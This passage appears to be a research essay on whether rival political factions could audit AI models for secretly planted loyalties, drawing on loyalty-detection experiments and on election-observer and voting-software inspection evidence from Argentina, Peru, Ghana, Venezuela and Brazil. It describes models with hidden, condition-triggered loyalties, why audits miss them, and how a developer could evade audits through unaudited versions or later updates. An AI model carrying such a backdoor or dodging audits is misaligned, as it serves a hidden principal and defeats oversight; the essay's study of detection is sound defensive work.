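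However, real probes aren't independent. Suppose one prompt in ten always exposes the loyalty and the other nine never do. The average hit rate is 10%, but an auditor who picks one prompt and repeats it 29 times has a 10% chance of success, not the 95% that independent probes would give. The auditor needs 29 different ideas, and one person's ideas tend to fail for the same reason. When auditors in Lamerton and Roger's tests had only the name, the best single result was 5 hits in 30 attempts, but those attempts came from 10 prompts, so as few as two good prompts could account for all five hits. This may modestly support using mixed teams, whose members might write more varied prompts, although nobody seems to have tested that on a model with a hidden loyalty.

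The samples are also small. Even if all 30 attempts had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for 5 hits would run from about 7% to 34%. An auditor would need about 42 probes for a 95% chance of at least one hit at the bottom of that range, and about 8 at the top. The zeros are uncertain too, because a method that works 2% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing 150 independent attempts in a row. The hit rate without a name may therefore be very low rather than zero, a difference that matters to an auditor with a large budget.

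Auditors also have to recognise a hit. In the tests with fixed prompts, an AI judge flagged possible hits, but when the researchers checked them by hand, only 67% of the flags were correct. An audit with thousands of probes would produce many flags to check, and rival factions could easily disagree about which ones are real hits.

### What a faction could put on the list

An auditor could in theory test every likely principal with every likely activation condition. Lamerton and Roger think this would cost too much for even a moderately broad search, and suggest ranking the candidates by how plausible a threat they are. Suppose there are 200 possible principals and 50 possible conditions, and each combination takes 20 automated audits. The full search would take 200,000 audits. If two factions each named five different suspects, testing only those ten would take 10,000.

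The shorter search helps only if the real principal is on the list. A neutral expert could write down the president, the party leaders and the developer's chief executive in a few minutes, so the factions would help only by adding less obvious names, such as a donor who recently invested in the developer or a state official with ambitions for higher office. An opponent may know about these people and be more willing to name them than a neutral auditor who hopes to be hired again. This guess about politics seems plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

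Opponents may also know what a suspect would want from a loyal model. A governor's rivals, for example, know which investigation the governor would like to bury, which suggests a situation to test the model on. They could therefore supply a guess at the activation condition as well as the name. In the table above, having both pieces of information raised the hit rate on the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.0% to 16.7% but made no difference on the smallest model.

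A faction that suspects the right party but names the wrong senator will probably find almost no sign that it is close if the loyalty was carefully made. The three main models showed loyal behaviour in at most 1 of 100 test conversations about politicians other than their principal. The less selective model did so in 19 of 100, mostly when the politician resembled its principal politically.

Factions could also abuse the list. A faction loses nothing by naming a suspect, so it may add names out of spite, or so it can tell reporters that auditors are investigating the governor. Each extra name takes time to test and adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test wrongly flags a clean model 5% of the time, ten independent tests will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. One partial remedy is to give each faction a fixed number of tests, so that naming someone just to embarrass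 them leaves it with fewer tests for the people it really suspects.

### Why opposed advocates might search harder

Economists have asked more generally whether people with opposed interests bring out more evidence than one neutral investigator would.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who gets information from people with a stake in the decision. They can withhold information, but the decision-maker can verify what they disclose. A shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between interested parties. If a seller could easily prove that a product is safe and doesn't, the buyer can assume the worst, which gives the seller a reason to disclose. A naive or poorly informed decision-maker won't draw that inference. Competition doesn't generally make up for this, but it can if the parties' interests are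 sufficiently opposed, because one side then wants to reveal what the other wants to hide.

Most readers of an AI audit, like the naive decision-maker, don't know which tests a good report should contain, so they would benefit from a rival auditor who can point out what is missing.

In that theory, the interested parties already have the information, but in an audit somebody has to find it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) addresses this problem. It assumes that investigators' rewards depend on the final decision, because nobody can observe how hard they worked. A neutral investigator is then expensive to motivate, since evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other.

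In a simplified version with invented numbers, a neutral investigator can search for evidence for each of two sides. Each search costs the investigator 1 and has a 40% chance of finding something. If evidence turns up for only one side, the decision goes that way, and otherwise nothing changes. The investigator gets paid only if something changes. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of payment, but searching both raises this only to 48%, because finding evidence for both sides leaves the decision unchanged. The reward has to be at least 12.5 for the extra 8 percentage points to cover the cost of the second search.

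Suppose each side instead has its own advocate, who is paid only if the decision goes that advocate's way. Each has a 24% chance of winning (0.4 × 0.6), so a reward of about 4.2 is enough. For the same amount of searching, the expected total payment is 2 for the two advocates and 6 for the neutral investigator. If each search had at least a 50% chance of finding something, no reward of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

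This applies only imperfectly to two parties that are each looking for a model loyal to the other. Evidence that a model serves a Republican doesn't cancel evidence that it serves a Democrat, because either would be a reason to withdraw it. A neutral auditor paid a bonus for each verified loyalty would have a reason to look for both.

The theory fits better when there is a single accusation. Suppose the model seems to go easy on a Democratic governor. The Republican auditor wants to show that this is favouritism, while the Democratic auditor wants to show that the model goes just as easy on every governor. A single neutral auditor who has spent a week building the case may be reluctant to spend another arguing against it. So the advocacy argument mostly supports having rivals act as accuser and defender on the same accusation.

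### Whether an AI audit meets the conditions

These models assume, to different degrees, that others can check the evidence, that the parties' interests really conflict, and that both sides have access to the facts. An AI audit only partly meets each condition.

If one team finds suspicious behaviour in a model, the other side can check the finding fairly easily. As long as the first team saves the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model, its rivals can rerun the probe many times and see how often the behaviour recurs. It is harder to check what the behaviour means, and harder still to check a claim that a team searched diligently and found nothing.

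Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, explains that readers who can't verify a report and know its author is biased will discount it, and will discount it more the further the author's interests are from their own. In the extreme case they ignore the report, so the author has no reason to do the research. A Republican nominee who says "I am convinced this model is loyal to the Democrats", with no probe that anyone can rerun, would persuade few Democrats. The same nominee would be much more believable if they reported a loyalty to a Republican.

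Stephenson also describes a more hopeful case, in which an agency and a legislature agree that a chemical should be banned if it causes cancer and left alone if it doesn't, but disagree about what to do when the science is unclear. The agency then has a stronger reason to get a clear answer, because otherwise the legislature will decide the unclear case its own way. Rival parties might likewise agree, at least in public, that a model with a proven loyalty must be withdrawn, but disagree about what to do if auditors find only an odd pattern in a few replies. The party that expected to lose that argument would then have a reason to investigate further.

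The parties' interests clearly conflict if the suspected principal is one party's leader. They conflict much less if the suspect is a chief executive who donates to both parties, and both parties may prefer not to name that person.

If the suspect is a hostile foreign state, both parties want the loyalty found, but each may leave the work to the other. Stephenson calls this free riding and thinks it is the usual danger when several investigators look for the same kind of information. It matters less if their contributions complement each other. In his example, two pieces of information are worth 10 together, one alone is worth 3, and each costs 6 to obtain. One investigator won't pay 12 to gain 10. But if two investigators each expect the other to obtain one piece, each will pay 6 to raise the value from 3 to 10, though neither will act if each expects the other to do nothing. Names and technical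 skill seem to complement each other, since the black-box methods failed without a name and a name is useless to someone who can't test it. This suggests that factions should supply the suspects and engineers should run the probes, instead of each faction running its own complete search for the same foreign state.

Both sides need equal access to the model, with the same tools and time. If the Republicans' engineers can run a million probes and the Democrats' engineers only a thousand, the Democrats will struggle to make accusations or defend themselves against them. Only those who planted the loyalty start with real knowledge of it, and they will keep quiet. Nobody can safely infer guilt from a party's silence, as the buyer could with the seller, because an innocent party cannot prove that no model serves it.

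Even with equal access, strong suspicion can lead auditors to report selectively. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, modelled an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different view of the facts. The more they disagree, the more incentive the adviser has to look for information, and the less of it the adviser reveals. A Republican who is sure the model favours Democrats might run 500 probes and report only the three that support that view. A rival on the team could object only after seeing the other 497, so a joint team would need a complete log of both sides' probes.

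### Evidence from judges, Wikipedia editors and credit analysts

No experiment has had politically mixed and politically uniform teams look for the same planted loyalty. The closest evidence comes from mixed or partisan groups doing other kinds of skilled work.

Cross and Tiller, in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), studied American federal appeals courts, which assign three judges at random to each case. The *Chevron* rule told these judges to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Cross and Tiller looked at cases where the rule conflicted with the policy that most of the panel probably preferred, based on party. Panels drawn entirely from one party followed the rule about 33% of the time, compared with about 62% for panels with one member from the other party.

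Their explanation is that the outnumbered judge on a mixed panel is a potential whistleblower, who can write a dissent and alert a higher court. Judges were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that mixed panels just got easier cases. But deference to the agency is a rough measure of obedience to *Chevron*, which also let judges overrule an agency when the law was clear, so a judge who refused to defer could still be following it. Legal scholars also disagree about the whistleblower explanation, which Kim rejects and Linkous and Tiller defend in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*.

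If the explanation is right, one opponent can make a majority more careful even without the votes to win. That would help auditors report what they find. It is little evidence that an opponent would help them find hidden loyalties, since all three judges read the same arguments and record, and nobody had hidden the relevant law. The whistleblower also needed an established rule to point to and a higher court to complain to. AI auditors have no settled definition of a loyal model and may have nobody to appeal to.

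Editing Wikipedia is closer to joint research. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' politics from whether they mostly edited liberal or conservative articles, and checked this with a survey of editors. Articles with a balanced mix of strongly liberal and strongly conservative editors were higher quality than those whose editors leaned the same way. The difference was largest for political articles but also appeared in science. The mixed groups debated longer on the articles' discussion pages and relied more on Wikipedia's rules.

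This held even in science, which is encouraging. But the editors chose which articles to work on and could leave when they liked, so the mixed groups may have consisted of unusually patient partisans. A party's nominees could be much less patient. Wikipedia editors also work mainly from published sources, and later editors can add what earlier ones missed, whereas an audit team has a few weeks to find something that somebody has deliberately concealed.

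*Partisan Professionals* (Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2021) studied individual experts rather than mixed teams. It matched credit-rating analysts to voter registration records and compared Democrats and Republicans who covered the same company in the same quarter. Analysts whose party did not hold the presidency lowered ratings more often, and the two groups diverged sharply around the 2016 election. Differences between companies can't explain the gap, because each comparison was within a single company.

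This supports the case for including both parties, since professional training evidently didn't remove the effect of politics on judgement. An audit team drawn from one party might read ambiguous results in a consistently partisan way even if its members were honest. But the study doesn't show that putting Democrats and Republicans on one team would correct the error, because it compared separate analysts' ratings. Nor does it show that partisans notice more. Analysts whose party was out of power were more pessimistic, and a pessimistic auditor could raise the false-alarm rate as easily as the hit rate. Auditors may also never learn that they wrongly flagged a model with no hidden loyalty, whereas credit analysts eventually find out whether a company has defaulted.

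## What party observers achieve at elections

Political parties have long watched each other's conduct at elections, so elections are the best place to see what rivals achieve when they inspect the same thing. A party observer, also called a poll watcher, party agent or witness, is someone a party names to watch voting or counting. Every American state except West Virginia allows party observers in some form, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Poll Watchers and Public Opinion*.

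### What observers may see and contest

*Who monitors the monitor?* (Casas, Díaz and Trindade, 2014) describes the role of party observers at Argentina's 2011 national elections. Each party could normally have one observer, with a permit from the party, at each polling station, typically a table outside a school classroom. The officials were local citizens drawn at random. Observers could watch them count the votes but couldn't count votes themselves. They could also challenge a voter's identity or the officials' ruling on a ballot. After the count, everyone present signed the tally sheet, and observers added the name of their party.

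Most objections concern incorrectly marked ballots. In *The Effect of Partisan Poll Watchers in Presidential Runoff Elections*, Pardo gives examples from Peru, where a voter might mark the candidate's photograph instead of the party's logo, or circle the logo instead of putting a cross on it. That party's observer argues for counting the vote, and the other party's observer argues against it.

Peruvian officials destroy the ballots after the count, so the tally sheet is the only record of the votes at each polling station. A party that holds a signed copy from every station can add up the votes and compare its total with the official one. Anyone who wants to falsify the result must then either do it in the room, in front of a rival's observer, or announce a total that contradicts tally sheets the officials signed.

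International observers have much less at stake locally. The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which observer organisations endorsed at the United Nations in October 2005, excludes anyone with a political or economic conflict of interest. Under it, missions also should not accept funding from the government whose election they are watching, which is stricter than any of the American arrangements for AI auditors. The political scientist Lauren Prather says in NCSL's *Do Poll Watchers Increase Voter Confidence?* that by about 2015, 80% of elections had at least one international monitoring group. But a mission of a few dozen or a few hundred people can visit only a small share of a country's polling stations, while a large party can put a volunteer in most of them.

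### Argentina's alphabetical tables

The effect of party observers is hard to measure because parties recruit volunteers where they already have voters. In the Argentine data, a party's vote share was about 20 percentage points higher at tables where it had an observer than at tables without one, but almost all of that gap reflects where the party's supporters live.

Casas and colleagues therefore compared tables within the same school. Argentina assigns voters to a school's tables alphabetically, so one table might serve people named García and the next people named González, with no obvious reason for their politics to differ. In 2011, men and women also shared tables at a presidential election for the first time, so parties couldn't use earlier presidential results to identify tables where they had strong support. The study covered 31,350 tables in Buenos Aires province, and most parties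 had far too few volunteers to cover them all. A party might have an observer at one table in a school and not at the next, and which table got the observer was almost random.

The comparison isn't perfectly random, because only the voters were assigned to tables alphabetically. Observers from different parties tended to gather at the same tables, so a table with an observer from one party often had observers from others too. Controlling for the total number of observers at a table barely changed the estimates.

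Casas, Díaz and Trindade (2017) found that an observer raised the party's own vote count by 1.5% on average, and by up to 6% for some parties. The average table had about 281 valid votes, so a party with 15% of them had about 42, and its observer added roughly 0.6 of a vote. The paper's 2014 version attributes a 6% effect to Coalición Cívica, which won 1.8% of the presidential vote, or about five votes per table, so its observer added about a third of a vote. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's party, which had observers at about 90% of tables and won easily, gained nothing measurable from them.

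### Protecting votes and tilting the count

This effect, which Casas and colleagues call a bias, could also come from observers preventing fraud against their own party. In 2011, Argentine voters chose a party's printed ballot paper from a pile in the booth, and each party's observer had to keep its pile stocked. If someone stole a party's papers and it had no observer there to replace them, its supporters might be unable to vote for it. The researchers found no effect on turnout, which is evidence against ballot stuffing, and no suspicious pattern in the last digits of the counts. Missing ballot papers also accounted for 73% of the complaints that an Argentine monitoring group received through its website in 2013.

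If theft explains the result, a party's count was more accurate at tables where it had an observer, and parties that couldn't find enough volunteers lost votes. But some observers may have taken part in the theft. Blank votes rose by about 3% when the president's party had an observer present, which would make sense if that observer was helping to make other parties' ballot papers disappear. The boost from having an observer also disappeared in municipalities with more civic spirit, which the researchers measured by organ donation and turnout.

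Ascencio and Rueda (2019), in *Partisan Poll Watchers and Electoral Manipulation*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion about Mexico. They found that in elections to the Chamber of Deputies, a party did better where it had representatives at the polling station, apparently because the representatives influenced the result. By modelling how parties place their representatives, they also found that parties send them where they expect their opponents to do the same. This suggests that the representatives are mainly there for protection, even though they often take part in irregularities.

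Peru offers a cleaner test of what happens when both sides have observers present. A single official ballot lists all the candidates, so nobody can steal one party's papers, and a presidential runoff has only two parties. Pardo used data from 258,288 polling stations in the 2011, 2016 and 2021 runoffs to compare classrooms within the same school, controlling for how each classroom had voted in the first round. The table shows the average difference from classrooms with no party observer.

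| Observers present | Winner's margin over loser | Null votes | Length of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning party only | +0.31 points | +0.01 points | +0.13 minutes |
| Losing party only | −0.38 points | −0.11 points | −0.56 minutes |
| Both parties | −0.01 points | −0.08 points | +1.27 minutes |

A lone observer shifted the margin towards their own party, but the effects of two opposing observers cancelled out almost exactly. With both present, officials rejected slightly fewer ballots and took about 3% longer to count, probably because there was more arguing. The cancellation is the most encouraging result in the election literature for a rival-faction audit, because it suggests that using partisan observers is less dangerous than using them from only one side.

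Pardo points out that a lone observer's effect is larger than the winning margins in 2016 and 2021, both about 0.2 points. But the effect applies only in classrooms with a lone observer. In 2021, the losing party was alone in 12.9% of classrooms and the winning party in 5.1%, so the net national effect was probably about 0.03 points in the loser's favour, too little to change the result. Neither party had an observer in about half of the classrooms that year.

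Parties may have more influence when their representatives run the polling station instead of just watching it. Party representatives run polling stations in Paraguay, and *Getting a seat at the table* (Duarte and Carrizosa, 2025) estimates that these partisan poll workers reduce an opposing party's vote share by up to 1.1 percentage points.

### Neutral observers in Ghana

The best experiment on election observers studied non-partisan ones. In *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016) describe working with a coalition of civic groups that sent observers to polling stations for Ghana's 2012 elections. They randomly assigned each of 60 constituencies to have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of its sampled stations, then randomly chose which stations got them. This let them measure both the observers' effect at the stations they watched and whether parties moved their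 cheating elsewhere.

Observers reduced cheating at the polling stations they watched. Turnout was about 4.5 percentage points lower at stations with an observer. Randomly assigned observers shouldn't stop honest people from voting, so the difference probably consists of fraudulent votes. Voter intimidation was about 7 percentage points less common.

Parties also seem to have adapted by moving intimidation to stations without an observer. In closely contested constituencies, intimidation at these stations was 24 points more common under 50% coverage than under 30%. Under 80% coverage it was only 10 points more common than under 30%, which is a little odd, since parties would have had the most intimidation to relocate at that level. In party strongholds, higher coverage reduced intimidation even at stations without an observer.

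It is less certain that parties also moved fraud. Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2017) say in their published abstract that parties moved fraud in strongholds, and Hanson, in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a policy brief on the experiment, describes the effect there as very large. But the 2016 version describes its results on this point as statistically weak and calls for further research.

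The evidence from Ghana is also a reason not to rely on party observers alone. Both major parties may have agents at every polling station, and at stations without a neutral observer, the researchers typically interviewed agents from both about intimidation. So the neutral observers seem to have prevented cheating that the parties' own agents had not, possibly because a dominant party can pressure the opposition's agents in its strongholds. A faction's auditor could be just as vulnerable if the principal controlled their next job.

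### Venezuela's tally sheets

The Venezuelan presidential election of 28 July 2024 is the clearest recent example of what signed tallies can do. Just after midnight, the government-aligned National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51% of the vote, against 44% for opposition candidate Edmundo González. The council never published results for individual polling stations.

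But each voting machine had printed a tally sheet when voting ended, and party witnesses had a right to a copy. The opposition had recruited witnesses across the country, who collected the sheets for volunteers to scan. Within days the opposition had posted sheets from more than 80% of the machines online. These sheets gave González about 67% of the vote and Maduro about 30%. The government called them forgeries but never published a set of its own.

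The opposition had a motive to forge the tally sheets, so outside checks mattered. The Associated Press extracted the votes from almost 24,000 sheets, covering 79% of the machines, though it could not verify that the sheets were authentic. They showed 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. The electoral council reported about 12.4 million votes in total, which leaves a little over 2 million for the missing machines. Maduro would still have lost if he had won all of those votes. A United Nations panel of four experts found the security features of the originals on every sheet in a small sample. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the election, concluded that it could not be considered democratic. Its head of mission later showed original sheets to the Organization of American States and said that González had won.

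The Carter Center had 17 people in a country with about 30,000 voting machines, and the government had withdrawn its invitation to European Union observers in May. Neutral observers couldn't have collected the tally sheets themselves, but few people abroad would have trusted the sheets on the opposition's word alone.

Maduro stayed in power anyway. Venezuela's supreme court upheld the official result in August, González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Party witnesses can expose a false count but have no power to correct it. A joint audit team would have the same limitation if a government or developer could ignore its report.

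### Whether observers from both parties raise trust

Even observers who find nothing might make a losing side more willing to accept the result. *Partisan Poll Watchers and Americans' Perceptions of Electoral Fairness* (Cohen and Sheagley, 2024) reports three survey experiments on this question with national samples. In two of them, respondents compared imaginary elections whose details varied at random. Americans generally thought an election was fairer if observers from both parties or state-employed observers were present, especially if the observers wore identification badges. They thought it less fair if only one party had observers, though they were more tolerant of this when that party was their own.

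The researchers also found that news stories about observers acting in bad faith reduced trust among both Republicans and Democrats. In 2020, for example, large groups that included partisan observers crowded polling sites in Michigan and tried to enter rooms where officials were counting votes, according to States United's *Midterms 2022*.

In *When Do Voters See Fraud?*, Mbozi (2024) showed 390 people in Malawi and Kenya pairs of imaginary tally sheets and asked which was more reliable. They preferred sheets signed by a party agent, and this didn't depend on whether they supported that agent's party. Her respondents came from an online panel and were more educated than the general population, so rural voters might react differently.

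Both studies measured reactions to imaginary elections, so neither can show how supporters of a candidate who has just lost would feel. Joint audits of AI models could also earn trust they don't deserve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and a joint audit that would detect such a loyalty 2% of the time finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance of a loyalty falls only to 4.9%. Voters who see that a Democrat and a Republican both signed the report might feel far more reassured than that small drop justifies.

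### What carries over to a model

Someone with no training can see which name is marked on a ballot and count the votes. Observers from rival parties will agree about nearly every ballot because both can see the right answer. In Peru's runoffs, officials rejected only about 6% of votes as null, so observers had fairly few ballots to argue about. A model's loyalty is not visible in this way, and a layperson can't check whether an expert has judged it correctly. If a model gives one governor slightly kinder answers than it gives others, auditors from rival factions may dispute nearly all of the evidence.

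Cancelling out is also less useful in an audit than in an election. Peru's two observers pushed the result in opposite directions, and the margin came out about the same as if neither had been there, because an election result is a sum in which opposite errors can offset each other. An audit has to determine whether a model is loyal to someone. If one faction insists that it is and the other insists that it isn't, no midpoint is likely to be right. Opposing pressure might still help with smaller questions that have a numerical answer, such as how often a given prompt produces a suspicious reply.

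Of the election practices, the signed tally carries over best to AI audits. Both factions could sign the joint team's log of probes and a digital fingerprint of the model, and each could keep a copy. Nobody could then quietly drop an awkward result or claim that the team had tested a different model. Most people would still need an expert to interpret the log, a problem that also arises in countries that let parties inspect vote-recording software.

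A party observer is in the room when any cheating would have to happen, and can object before officials sign the results. An AI auditor usually starts work after training, when any hidden loyalty is already in the model. The closest equivalent to a party observer would be someone who watches the developer assemble the training data and train the model, and who knows enough to notice a poisoned batch of data.

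Ghana's parties seem to have moved some of their intimidation to stations without observers, and a developer could similarly put a hidden loyalty in models that the factions don't audit. If they audit only the public version, an executive could put the loyalty in a version for the army, or add it in an update a month later. Ghana's civic coalition made such evasion harder by not revealing which stations would have an observer until the polls opened. Factions could similarly choose at short notice which of a developer's models to examine, if the developer had to give them a complete list.

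## When parties inspect voting software

Political parties in Brazil can send people to read the voting software before an election, which makes the country one of the closest working precedents for an audit by rival factions. The voting machines are electronic and keep no paper record of each vote, so a losing party can't ask for a recount of ballots. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the software, runs the elections and judges complaints about them. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it could rule on accusations against its own model.

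### How Brazil opens and seals its code

The court's audit rules, TSE's *Resolução nº 23.673* (2021), let every political party inspect the source code, the human-readable form of a program. The bar association, public prosecutors, Congress, the Federal Police, the Brazilian Computer Society and accredited universities have the same right. These groups can also form a consortium, so rival parties could send a joint team.

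Access begins 12 months before the first round of voting. Inspectors work at the court's headquarters in Brasília, in what Rápido no Ar's *TSE abre código-fonte de urna eletrônica para as eleições de 2024* describes as a glass-walled room in the basement. They have no internet connection, can't bring recording devices and must sign a confidentiality agreement. They can compare successive versions of the code, and can run commercially available analysis tools on the court's computers if they submit a plan 15 days ahead. They can share the results with other inspectors in the room, but can't print or copy them. The court has 10 working days to answer a technical question, and another 10 if the question is complex.

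An AI developer would probably want similar restrictions to protect its model's weights. But under these restrictions, a party that finds something odd can't take the evidence out of the building to an expert of its choice. It has to persuade the expert to come in or rely on the court's explanation.

When the software is finished, the court holds a ceremony that lasts at least three days. Its staff compile the source code into files that a machine can run, and inspectors can check that these files match the code they read. For each file, the staff then calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Party representatives can add their own digital signatures to the court's. The court stores the files on discs that nobody can overwrite, in a signed envelope in its safe. Parties then have five days to challenge the programs.

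The court finished this step for the 2026 elections on 4 September, a month before the first round, according to Correio Braziliense's *Segurança das urnas* (2026). It gave the hashes to the inspecting bodies and published them online, as TNOnline's *TSE conclui lacração dos sistemas eleitorais que serão usados nas eleições* (2026) reports. The day before the vote, staff confirmed that four systems installed at the court still matched the sealed versions (Agência Brasil, *TSE faz teste final de sistemas e emite zerézima*, 2026). But a matching hash only shows that a file is unchanged, so an AI model that already had a hidden loyalty when it was sealed would pass this check.

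### Testing the machines on election day

Brazil also tests a sample of voting machines with votes whose correct total is already known. On the day before the election, each inspecting body present chooses one polling station. If they choose too few or too many, a lottery adds or removes stations. Officials have already prepared the machines by then, so anyone who tampered with them could not have known which ones would be tested.

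Party representatives fill in enough paper ballots for 75% to 82% of the station's registered voters, marking them however they like. During voting hours, public employees type these ballots into the machine while a camera streams the test online. At 5 p.m. they compare the machine's result with a separate record of the same ballots.

Under the quotas in the rules as amended to 2024, each of Brazil's 26 states and its federal district tests between 20 and 33 machines this way. That comes to between 540 and 891 of the 499,248 voting machines that TNOnline's *TSE* (2026) reports for the October 2026 election. If someone had corrupted 1% of the machines, spread evenly across the country, the chance that a random sample of 540 would include at least one is

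1 − 0.99⁵⁴⁰ ≈ 99.6%

If only one machine in a thousand were corrupted, the small sample would have about a 42% chance of catching the fraud. It is therefore good at catching widespread fraud but could easily miss fraud aimed at a few towns.

The calculation also assumes that a corrupt machine miscounts votes during the test. A machine that could detect a test might count correctly until the test ended. In the ordinary test, officials unlock the machine for each vote with no real voter present. The court therefore runs 5% to 10% of the tests near polling places, where volunteers who have just voted unlock the machine with their fingerprints. An AI auditor would have a similar reason to make tests resemble ordinary use.

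In October 2026, 55 auditors from the Federal Court of Accounts watched the tests of Brazil's voting machines, and the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) said that nobody had reported a problem by 10 a.m. Rival parties write the test ballots, which is the more useful feature for an AI audit. Factions could likewise write test questions that the developer hasn't seen. But the parties in Brazil agree that 40 ballots for a candidate should produce 40 votes, whereas factions may not agree on how a loyal model's answer differs from an unbiased one.

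### How many parties sent inspectors

Very few parties have used their right to read the code. The Federal Police were the only outside body to inspect it for the 2018 elections, and in 2020 only they and federal prosecutors did, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Inspeção antecipada de urnas eletrônicas é ignorada por partidos e Ministério Público*. The court had previously opened the code six months before each election. In October 2021 it opened the code a year ahead, partly to answer President Jair Bolsonaro's attacks on the voting machines, but a month later no party had come to inspect it.

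Some parties explained their absence. The MDB said it had never questioned the machines' security, and the PSDB said it trusted the court. The Workers' Party said it still intended to name someone. The PSL and Republicanos, which had cast the most votes in the lower house for adding printed votes, didn't reply. Staying away makes some sense for parties that trust the machines, but the parties that wanted a paper record hadn't come either.

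*Moraes lacra sistema de urnas*, in O Popular, reports that representatives of some parties attended the sealing ceremony in September 2022. The PTB was the only party among the outside signatories that F3 Notícias listed. But watching the ceremony or signing is much easier than reading the code.

The 2026 record is a little better. União Brasil became the first party to inspect the new code on 25 May, more than seven months after it opened for inspection (JD1 Notícias' *União Brasil faz primeira inspeção dos códigos-fonte das Eleições 2026 no TSE* (2026)). Jovem Pan's *CGU termina análise dos códigos-fonte dos sistemas eleitorais para 2026* (2026) names União Brasil and no other party among the bodies that had inspected the code by late August. The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, had asked every party's leaders to do more to monitor the system. At the sealing, he thanked the parties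 for taking part but didn't say which ones had (Nunes Marques's *Encerramento da Cerimônia de Assinatura Digital e Lacração dos Sistemas Eleitorais* (2026)). So only one party out of about thirty is confirmed to have inspected the code, though Jovem Pan's list may be incomplete and the true total could be higher.

The inspections can also be brief. The federal comptroller's staff spent two days on theirs. The national council that oversees prosecutors sent one systems analyst on its first technical visit, according to Correio Braziliense's *CNMP faz primeira inspeção nos códigos-fonte das urnas eletrônicas no TSE* (2026). Visits like these can show how the system works, but they are far too short to find a carefully hidden flaw in a large body of code.

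Outsiders who try to break the machines have been more productive. The court runs a public security test in which anyone can apply to examine the code and attack the system. In the 2023 test, 33 participants found five problems that needed correcting, and investigators from the Federal Police and a university returned in May 2024 to check the fixes (Itabira Online). The participants had technical skill and a plan of attack, and they did not have to represent a party.

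The low turnout casts doubt on the assumption, in the invented figures used earlier, that rival factions look for a loyalty 90% of the time. If they look only 30% of the time, the chance of exposure with the better method falls from 38% to about 13%. A neutral auditor assigned by lottery would have about a 30% chance of exposing the loyalty. A right to inspect may therefore not be enough, and a law might have to fund the factions' auditors and require them to attend.

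Parties may skip the inspection because good programmers cost money, or because each party hopes another will do the work. They may also want to be able to blame the software if they lose, which is harder after inspecting the code and finding nothing.

### The Liberal Party's challenge in 2022

Bolsonaro lost the presidential runoff on 30 October 2022 to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. On 22 November, Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the court to throw out the votes from every machine older than the 2020 model, about 59% of the machines in the runoff. By the party's count, Bolsonaro had won about 51% of the votes on the remaining machines.

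The complaint concerned the machines' logs, which record events such as when a machine starts up and when someone votes. Each log should contain its machine's identification number, but the party's consultants found that the older models all recorded the same wrong number. The party argued that nobody could reliably match these logs to their machines, so nobody could trust the votes.

The defect was real, and independent computer scientists who spoke to the Associated Press accepted this, but they said that it didn't affect the count and that officials could identify each machine in other ways. *Resposta Tecnica ao Requerimento do Partido Liberal* (2022), a technical reply to the party, describes two of these ways. Each machine carries a physical inventory number, and when officials load its software at a public ceremony, the process generates a code that links the machine to a particular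 polling station. A wrong number in one field of the log doesn't remove these identifiers, and the party had no evidence that the fault had changed a vote.

The party had also challenged only the runoff. Voters had used the same machines in the first round on 2 October, when the Liberal Party won more seats in the lower house than any other party. If the fault invalidated the machines' votes, it put those seats in doubt too. Alexandre de Moraes, then the court's president, gave the party 24 hours to extend its complaint to the first round, but it refused.

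Moraes rejected the case on 23 November and fined the party's coalition 22.9 million reais (about $4.3 million at the time) for bringing it in bad faith. He soon released the other two parties in the coalition from the fine, and the full court upheld the decision in December.

The demand to include both rounds was a good test of the party's sincerity, and AI auditors could use a similar one. A faction that treats a pattern of answers as proof that a model is loyal to its opponent should have to accept the same pattern as proof of loyalty to its own leader. The fine is harder to copy because the TSE was punishing a complaint about its own software. Such fines may discourage cynical accusations, but if an AI developer could impose them, an honest auditor with an uncertain finding might stay silent.

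### Whether earlier access reduced the dispute

The extra six months of access didn't prevent the 2022 challenge. In November 2021, Bolsonaro said the next year's vote would be trustworthy because the court had invited the armed forces and other bodies to take part. But the military didn't ask to see the code until August 2022, when the defence minister requested "most urgent" access to files that had been open since October 2021 (Itabira Online (2022)).

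After the election, the defence ministry reported that it had found no fraud, but that it couldn't rule out malicious code because its inspectors had limited access. Both statements could be true of almost any large program, but Bolsonaro's supporters could treat the second as a reason for doubt. On 8 January 2023, thousands of them stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

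The TSE removed the armed forces from its list of inspectors in 2023, saying that analysing election software isn't part of their constitutional role. During the 2026 campaign, a message circulating on WhatsApp claimed that the court had never let the armed forces see the code, although they had inspected it in 2022 (ContilNet Notícias' *TSE rebate mensagem sobre acesso militar ao código das urnas* (2026)).

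There is no good evidence that giving parties more than six months of access helped in the 2022 dispute, though the dispute might have been worse without the extra time. Most parties didn't use it, and people who already believed that the election was fraudulent had little reason to change their minds because a few experts had inspected the software in Brasília.

### Venezuela's software audit of 2005

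Venezuela provides the better evidence that political opponents can find a real flaw. On 23 November 2005, before the parliamentary election due on 4 December, the electoral authority let opposition technicians test a voting machine. Observers from the European Union and the Organization of American States (OAS) followed the audit. One of the technicians showed that someone could recover the order in which people had voted.

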